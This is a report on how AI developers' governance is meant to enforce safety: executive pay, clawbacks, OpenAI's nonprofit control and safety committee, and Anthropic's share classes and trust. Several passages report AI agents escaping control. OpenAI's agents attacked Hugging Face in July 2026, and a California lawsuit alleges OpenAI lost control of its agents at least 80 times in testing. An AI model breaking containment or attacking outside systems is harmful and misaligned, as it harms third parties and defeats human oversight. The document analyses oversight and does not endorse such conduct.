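In April 2024, a US government review board concluded that a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service was preventable (VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*). Microsoft then added security as a separate category in its executives' bonuses for the 2025 financial year, which ended in June 2025.

Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document a listed US company sends shareholders before they vote, has enough detail to calculate how much money was involved. Chief executive Satya Nadella had a target cash bonus of $7.5 million and a target share award of $50 million. The table shows each amount multiplied by the published weights.

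| What Microsoft measured | Weight | Nadella's target |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Azure and other cloud services revenue | 35% of share award | $17.5 million |
| Growth in other Microsoft cloud revenue | 35% of share award | $17.5 million |
| Growth in consumer services revenue | 15% of share award | $7.5 million |
| Growth in Xbox content and services revenue | 15% of share award | $7.5 million |
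| Company revenue and operating income | 70% of cash bonus | $5.25 million |
| Security | 10% of cash bonus | $750,000 |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | 10% of cash bonus | $750,000 |
| Culture | 10% of cash bonus | $750,000 |

In Microsoft's share award, security carried a tenth as much weight as Xbox. The award also depends on how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large companies over three years, which can reduce it by a quarter or increase it by half.

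The independent directors gave Nadella 140% out of a possible 200% for security, which earned him about $1.05 million, or roughly 1% of his total pay for the year. He would have received $1.5 million for a perfect score and nothing for a zero.

Microsoft publishes the threshold, target, maximum and actual result for revenue and operating income, so a reader can check the score. For security, it lists achievements, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme. That figure measures effort but doesn't show how much safer customers became. An outsider can't tell what security results would have earned Nadella 100% or 50%. The directors also considered input from other senior executives and Nadella's evaluation of his own performance.

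Michaely's results suggest that this discretion has some advantages. Directors can respond to a serious breach that a formula would miss. They gave security the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores, although it was still well above target.

Nadella's largest known loss of pay over security came outside the bonus formula, when he asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, before the security category existed. He received $5.2 million (GeekWire), about half of what he would otherwise have received, so the reduction was more than three times the most the new category can pay. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million that year, because most of it came in shares. In the 2026 financial year, his total pay fell by about $6 million to $90.6 million, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes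 to weaker Xbox revenue.

Microsoft's clawback policy lets it take back pay after restated accounts or misconduct. A serious security failure that involved neither might not qualify. The company pays the security bonus every year, but intruders can go unnoticed for more than a year. Shareholders don't seem troubled by this, as almost 92% of votes supported the pay plan in 2025 (Microsoft (2025)).

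Microsoft also develops AI models, but its 2025 bonus plan gave AI safety no separate weight. The board credited Nadella with promoting responsible AI as part of his culture score, and the pay committee mentioned similar work by Brad Smith, the company's president. Neither item was scored separately, so nobody can tell how much pay depended on either. OpenAI publishes no proxy statement, so outsiders can't check whether it pays executives for safety. It helps to check whether a listed developer's pay plan has a named AI safety measure with its own weight, because a general reference to responsibility need not affect anyone's pay.

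### A $1 million bonus against a $1 billion stake

Suppose an executive owns shares worth $1 billion and will lose a $1 million safety bonus if they break a promise to delay a launch. If the delay lowers the share price by 1%, keeping the promise costs them $10 million, ten times the bonus. The bonus makes up for the loss only if the price falls by 0.1% or less.

| Value of the executive's shares | Cost of a 1% fall | Fall that a $1 million bonus offsets |
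|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the board is certain to notice the breach and withhold the bonus. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the bonus would be worth $100,000 as an incentive to keep the promise, and would offset a fall of 0.01% for the executive with $1 billion.

A safety bonus can therefore matter to a hired manager or the head of a safety team, but it would hardly matter to someone like Dario Amodei, whose wealth changes by about $197 million with each 1% move in Anthropic's share price. The bonus could still help by making the board discuss safety every year. To influence the largest shareholders, a financial incentive would have to put part of their stake at risk.

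### Deferral and clawback at banks

Regulators tried something close to this after the 2008 financial crisis. Many bankers had collected bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. In 2009, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, called for banks to defer 40% to 60% of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years and to award at least half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments.

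Deferring pay gives bad news time to emerge. If it does, the bank can cancel pay it hasn't yet handed over, which is called malus. Clawback means recovering money the executive has already received. Malus is usually easier to enforce because the bank still holds the money.

The UK adopted some of the strictest rules on bank bonuses. From 2015, banks had to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, or up to ten for senior managers under investigation. Senior managers also had to wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, until regulators cut the wait to four in 2025. US regulators proposed deferral rules for large banks in 2011 and 2016 but did not adopt them.

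Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) found that after the UK's pay rules took effect, banks contributed less to risk in the wider financial system and more of their chief executives left voluntarily. The result is encouraging, but other banking rules were changing at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the pay rules.

In a theoretical paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) find that deferring pay for a moderate time reliably makes managers more careful only when they have good job options elsewhere, and that very long deferral backfires. Executives value delayed money less, so strong incentives become more expensive and a bank may offer weaker ones. Senior AI staff do have good options elsewhere, which somewhat strengthens the case for moderate deferral at AI firms.

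The multitask problem affects clawbacks too. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) examined US companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers at these companies manipulated accounting estimates less, but did more to boost short-term profits in ways the clawbacks did not cover, such as cutting research spending. A clawback for failed safety tests might encourage an executive to run fewer tests.

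Boards sometimes cancel or claw back the pay of their most senior executives. Wells Fargo pressed its employees to sell more accounts to each customer, and employees opened huge numbers of them without customers' permission. After the scandal, the bank's board cancelled or took back more than $130 million in pay awarded to its former chief executive and former head of retail banking. The board acted only after regulators had made the affair public, which is a reason to doubt that a board would claw back pay over a breach outsiders hadn't noticed.

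Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has required companies to have a clawback policy since 2023, but the rule applies only when a company restates its accounts. It also covers only pay that depends on meeting financial or share-price targets. It doesn't cover options and restricted stock units that vest only because an executive stays in the job, or shares a founder already owns.

An AI firm could write broader terms. Suppose the executive with $1 billion of shares agrees to place a fifth of them in a trust for five years and to lose them after a serious breach of the firm's safety commitment. In the report's inequality, this raises the personal penalty F to $200 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection and punishment, the expected loss is $20 million, as much as the executive would lose from a 2% fall in the share price. That is 20 times the loss from a $1 million bonus that the board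 was certain to withhold.

Deferral without a forfeiture clause would achieve much less, because the executive would still gain from anything that raised the share price over those five years. The contract would also have to define a serious breach and name someone to decide whether one had happened. If the executive could remove the directors who made that decision, the chance of losing the shares would probably be well below one in ten.

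## OpenAI, controlled by a nonprofit with nearly the same board

A nonprofit charity has the power to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

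Two documents from October 2025 contain the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Delaware would not object to the restructuring and lists its conditions, which largely match California's. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

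### From the Foundation to the company

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, in OpenAI's commercial company. As long as it keeps them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. California's text uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so it is unclear whether anyone else could remove a director, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that vote for directors.

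The Foundation's financial stake is separate from its control of the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company's ordinary equity when the restructuring closed, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. Microsoft therefore owned slightly more than the Foundation but could not elect any directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board.

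Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own directors could choose to give that control away by giving up the Class N shares. They must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. But the state has no veto and would have to go to court if it objected.

The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who call the restructuring a major loss for the public, put the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A launch delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. That is twice the minimum the Foundation said in March it would spend over the following year.

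The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The warrant works like an option with a very high exercise price, so its value rises with the volatility of the share price (positive vega). The directors receive none of this money, but those who care about the Foundation's grants have a reason to want the share price to rise, much as Anthropic's founders do with the shares they have pledged to charity.

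### What the directors may consider

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but on safety and security matters, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule also bars directors from protecting its $200 billion stake.

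This rule is stronger than anything in a voluntary safety framework because it is part of the company's charter, and dropping it would contradict an agreement that OpenAI can't end without California's consent. It also protects a cautious director, because shareholders would struggle to argue that their financial interests should have come first.

It is unclear which decisions the rule covers, though, because the charter doesn't define safety and security decisions, as Bracy notes. The rule clearly covers how to respond to a doubtful test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. A decision about how much computing power the safety team gets, or when to sell shares to the public, might count as ordinary business, in which case shareholders' interests would matter again.

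A director could also use the mission to justify a launch. OpenAI needs revenue to stay among the leading developers, and a director might sincerely believe that humanity is better off if it stays there. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Someone who holds that view can argue that releasing a model widely is a safety measure. A court would struggle to tell whether the director's actual motive was money.

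Few people could bring such a case. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, a statement of principles. Lévesque (2026) quotes it in *Public Good or Private Gain?*: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But members of the public generally can't sue over a duty owed to everyone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit.

The Charter also contains an unusual safety commitment. If a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this commitment and explain how it would carry it out. Keeping the commitment would be very expensive, and OpenAI's own leaders would probably decide whether a rival met the conditions.

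### Who decides on a release

Day to day, Altman, the chief executive, decides on a release after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule him. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore helping to review his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI reorganised the committee without Altman, gave it the power to delay a launch and made Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair.

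The memorandum keeps the SSC within the Foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release or demand extra safeguards. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It does not have to give advance notice of changes to the committee's membership, although the chair cannot sit on the company's board.

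The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

So the committee has delayed models, but OpenAI hasn't published which ones, for how long or at what cost. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

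Power over releases is less useful when the danger comes from a model still in testing. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, so it could have demanded better containment, but only if it knew about the problem. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the SSC's part-time members oversee the company.

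Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders undervalue the Foundation's oversight role. That may read too much into his words, because he had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research. His answer does suggest that the committee relies on company employees for its technical evidence.

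### Nine directors on two boards

In mid-2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in its account of its structure. The Foundation announced two more in July, both of whom also joined the company's board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but not to the company's board.

| Foundation director | Joined | Role on the company's board |
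|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Director |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Observer without a vote |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director |
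| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Observer without a vote |

Nine of the 11 Foundation directors therefore also run the company that the Foundation is supposed to control. If everyone votes, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, need four of those nine for a majority.

Kolter and Christiano have a better chance of blocking launches through the SSC. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on it with Kolter. If all three are still members and nobody but Christiano has joined, he and Kolter need only one more vote. But a board can normally change who sits on its committees, so a majority of the Foundation's directors could replace members who kept blocking launches.

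California and Delaware gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. Delaware requires only that two directors not sit on the company's board. California's wording refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had said that one would "transition" off the company's board. It appointed a newcomer instead, which left all nine shared directors in place. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum but argues that it missed the intent.

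OpenAI did more than the minimum in choosing Christiano for its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

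Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In that role, he will step aside from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so his appointment also deprives the government of some of his expertise.

### Why independence tests miss the overlap

OpenAI describes all the Foundation directors it listed in mid-2026, except Altman, as independent. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs BNY, a large financial services firm. Not For Private Gain notes that both firms are customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, sees the two appointments as preparation for a stock market listing.

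Even a director who has no such business tie and is completely free of Altman's influence can owe duties to two organisations with different interests. The stock exchange's tests don't cover this problem.

In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on two boards owe full loyalty to both. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both companies' boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. It concluded that paying up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's other directors never saw the study and agreed to $21.

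On paper, the two duties of OpenAI's directors should lead to the same decision on safety matters, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding them. Conflict is more likely to come from earlier business decisions. The nine people who sit on both boards approve revenue plans, contracts for computing power and launch schedules as company directors, and must judge as Foundation directors whether those plans left enough time for safety tests. Halting a launch could mean admitting that they had approved a bad schedule.

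The memorandum requires the shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training. It is unclear whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer to advise it when the two organisations disagree.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". A completely separate board might indeed learn about a problem too late, because it would know only what the company chose to tell it. But Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive everything its directors receive, without owing the company a director's duty. OpenAI could give more of the Foundation's directors the same observer rights and keep much of the benefit of the overlap.

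### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six people governed all of OpenAI. On the 17th, four of them (D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. The directors had the right to do this. No shareholder could vote them out, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

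But the staff could leave. Many of them owned equity, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

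The board could stand by its decision to fire Altman and control a company with hardly any staff, or it could reverse the decision. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

It is hard to know how much the money mattered. An employee with a million dollars of shares to sell had an obvious reason to sign. But many people at OpenAI admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed him. Colleagues may also have pressured one another.

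The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. They also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

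Toner gave a fuller account that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If Toner is right, the board's ability to oversee safety was part of the dispute, even though no dangerous model prompted the dismissal.

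The episode is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may be ineffective if staff threaten to leave together, particularly if a rich partner offers them jobs and computing power. How staff would react to a halted launch is less clear, since the episode is only weak evidence on that question. A board that cites a bad test result and asks for three more weeks is asking staff to accept much less than one that dismisses a popular leader without explanation, and some employees would probably support the delay. This makes the SSC's power to halt a release useful, since the committee can use it without trying to remove anyone.

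The financial pressure could be greater next time. Investors now value OpenAI at about ten times what they did in 2023, so a typical long-serving employee has far more to lose from a fall in the share price.

### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Charitable foundations control several large companies in northern Europe, especially in Denmark, where examples include the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School who has studied such companies for decades, found with Caspar Rose in 2004 that listed Danish companies owned by foundations performed about as well as others. This was surprising because nobody at a foundation gets rich when its company does well.

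In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that these companies had better reputations and offered better-paid, more stable jobs. These findings fit the idea that a foundation can resist short-term financial pressure, but they are less reassuring about whether it would dismiss a chief executive when necessary.

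The most relevant study for OpenAI, by Hansmann and Thomsen, compares 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008. Companies were more profitable when they had more "managerial distance", meaning that the foundation's board stood further apart from the company's management. This correlation doesn't show that distance raises profits, since a foundation may find it easier to stand back when its company is already doing well. Still, Denmark's voluntary code for these foundations recommends that most of a foundation's directors stay off the board of the company it owns, with an exception for some wholly owned holding companies. At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

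Novo Nordisk has a similar division between money and votes. Its foundation owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company lost ground in weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the company's directors did. The chair and six other directors left, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation, became chair of the company too. A foundation with a minority of the shares can therefore overrule the directors of a very large company, although here it did so to improve sales.

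The Danish evidence applies only partly to OpenAI. Most of the Danish companies are old, and founders often gave a company to a foundation after it had succeeded, so the sample may favour stable businesses. A Danish public authority also supervises the foundations. The studies measure profits, debt, jobs and survival, but not whether a company held back a dangerous product. They suggest that a nonprofit owner can be patient and competent, and they give some reason to prefer separate boards for the nonprofit and the company. They give little reason to expect a nonprofit owner to be more cautious about harm to outsiders.

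### The first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain checked what the public knew in September 2026 about 20 commitments in the two states' agreements. Its ratings, counted by category, were:

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for shared directors |
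| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Partially compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; conflict policies and committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; annual public report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that no outsider has seen evidence of a breach, so outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. Christiano's appointment after the assessment dealt with one of the two commitments that were still to be determined.

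The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" are debatable. Not For Private Gain infers from the Hugging Face attack that the company may not be putting the mission first, but a serious accident doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about shareholders' money. The doubt about independent directors rests on a wider test than the memorandum's, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. The complaint about resources is the most persuasive, because the Foundation had announced several people to run its grants but nobody to support the SSC.

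OpenAI says its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It could support that claim by publishing the contract with the SSC, which would show exactly what the committee can approve or block, and the September 2024 board resolution, which would show the limits of the committee's authority. Neither document would reveal technical secrets.

### What the attorneys general can do

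California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The document sets no fixed penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights.

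An attorney general can stop a charity from using its control of a company. In 2002 the Hershey Trust, which funds a school for children from poor families, tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily, and the trust gave up. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The attorney general was running for governor, and many local people, who were not the people the charity existed to help, feared for their jobs. An elected official may be willing to impose a huge cost on investors, but could do so for votes as much as for the charity's mission.

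Bonta has already subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents, as the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and the state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company. The complaint relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which California can also use against firms that have signed no memorandum. It names no executive or director, so for now the suit does little to raise the personal penalty, F, in the report's inequality.

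The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company replied that it investigated openly, published an independent report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations. If the state is right about the subpoenas, though, the regular meetings under the memorandum have not given it the information it needs.

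### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued it, arguing that it had betrayed its public mission by becoming a for-profit business, and lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). The jury found that he had sued too late, but California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring a claim over the misuse of charitable assets, so the state may still be able to raise questions that Musk could not.

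The testimony is more useful than the verdict to an outsider judging OpenAI's commitments. Kolter's two formal delays became public because a lawyer asked him about them under oath. OpenAI could routinely report such delays after each launch, naming the model and the reason. Outsiders could then see whether the committee becomes less active as the company approaches a stock market listing.

### A stock market listing

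OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed for a listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). On 4 November, Brockman said he thought the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

New shareholders would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's control, because the company normally needs the Foundation's approval to issue shares that vote for directors. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have to give that approval, and they would also be responsible for the success of the share sale. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

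Investors should be able to answer some of these questions from a public prospectus. They should look for the SSC's contract among the exhibits and check how it defines a safety decision and who can amend or end it.

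## Anthropic, where a trust picks the board majority and founders hold the other votes

Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The two bodies have similar purposes but different powers. The Foundation can appoint all of OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the firm and appoints just over half of the board, while the founders have most of the votes for the remaining seats. An outsider has to count votes to judge whether the trust could hold Anthropic to an expensive safety promise.

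### What each class of share votes on and earns

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes on | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share | A full share of the firm's value |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
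| T | The trust | The Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | Nothing |
| F | Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including votes for the other directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | Nothing |

The single Class F share always has slightly more votes than all the Class A shares together, so its votes rise when Anthropic sells more Class A shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for this structure among public companies.

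The founders also own roughly 22% of the Class A shares. If those shares carry their normal votes and all seven founders vote together, they have about 61% of the votes on general matters.

Each founder who is still with the company has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, however much stock they own (Financial Express). Any four of the seven can therefore decide how it is cast, though together they have a claim to only about 5% of the firm's value. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela need two others to agree with them.

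Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Until then, Google and Amazon have no general votes, but they can influence Anthropic in other ways. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2023 didn't depend on votes either.

### Seven seats, one of them shared

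Accounts of the board seem to disagree. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three by itself and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee.

The filing's wording fits both accounts. It describes a majority of the board as Class T directors and says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them. The consent rule would explain the word "generally", and thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The best reading is that the trust has four seats but can freely fill only three.

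| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 1 | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| 3 | Other stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC | The same stockholders |

La Nación expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on it, which the exemption for controlled companies allows. The committee can reject the trust's candidate but can't appoint its own, so the trust will probably have to propose someone both sides can accept.

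Once appointed, the director in the shared seat is unusually hard to remove because neither the trust nor the founders can do it alone. That could make this person the most independent member of the board. It could also leave the trust stuck with a director who always sides with management.

The director in the shared seat decides the vote when the trust's three directors all oppose the three elected by stockholders. If the trust could fill that seat freely too, its four directors could win every vote by voting together. But directors owe their duties to the company and needn't vote with whoever chose them, so real votes are less predictable.

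When Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board, Anthropic listed the other directors as the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, later became the seventh director. Anthropic said his appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority, so those appointees must be Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. It would help to know which of them holds the shared seat.

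Razavi's position has also changed, though less visibly. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a seat in 2023 for a director elected by investors in its Series C and later funding rounds. Razavi's firm, Spark Capital, led the Series C. Now that Anthropic is public, the founders' votes decide who fills every seat outside the trust's four, so the founders could replace her even if all the outside investors wanted her to stay.

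### What happens if the board ties

A seven-seat board can tie only if a seat is empty or a director is absent or abstains. The shared seat could easily stay empty for a while, leaving three directors on each side, because the trust and the nominating committee might not agree on a candidate.

Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs the support of a majority of the directors present. A tied motion fails, so the outcome depends on which side needs the board to act:

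| Motion | Result of a 3–3 tie |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | He stays |
| Stop a launch he has approved | The launch goes ahead |
| Approve a weaker safety policy | The existing policy stays |
| Approve a launch that relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create most of the risk | No launch |

These results assume that Anthropic's charter and bylaws don't give the chair a deciding vote. If they do, Daniela Amodei would break the tie.

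The table suggests that a safety commitment would be stronger if the board had to approve every high-risk launch. Anthropic's policy lets management decide most launches, so directors who want to delay one need a majority to block it. With required approval, management would need the majority, and a divided board would mean a delay.

Recusals could matter even more than the shared seat. If Dario Amodei and his sister both recused themselves from a vote on dismissing him, five directors would remain, and the trust's three freely chosen directors would be enough to dismiss him. If the siblings voted, dismissal would take four votes. Delaware law doesn't generally force either of them to recuse themselves.

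### Changing or overruling the trust

Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would weaken its powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the company's charter from before the listing, found strong protection for the trust. Anthropic could not take away the Class T stockholder's powers as long as the stock existed, and only the trust could choose to convert the stock into another class. The company also had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes.

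The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", which explains why its designers wanted a way to override the trustees if they made bad decisions. The required supermajority rose over time, so the trust would become harder to override as Anthropic's technology grew more powerful.

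The 2026 filing gives insiders a large part in any decision to overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, and they get votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An early employee who pledged 100,000 shares would have about 100 times as many votes as a newer one who pledged 1,000, so a fairly small group of long-serving staff may hold most of the Class E votes.

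How easily the founders could overrule the trustees depends on the exact rules. An investor should check "Description of Capital Stock" in the prospectus for whether the founders need a majority or a supermajority of the Class E votes, whether outside investors must also agree, and how much notice the trustees get.

The need for employee support is a real check on the founders. Many of the staff joined because they worry about AI risk, and their pledges suggest that they care about more than their own wealth. But the founders and employees both own shares, so they would lose money if the trust insisted on an expensive delay. An override would move the decision from the trustees, who have no financial interest in a launch, to two groups that have a large one.

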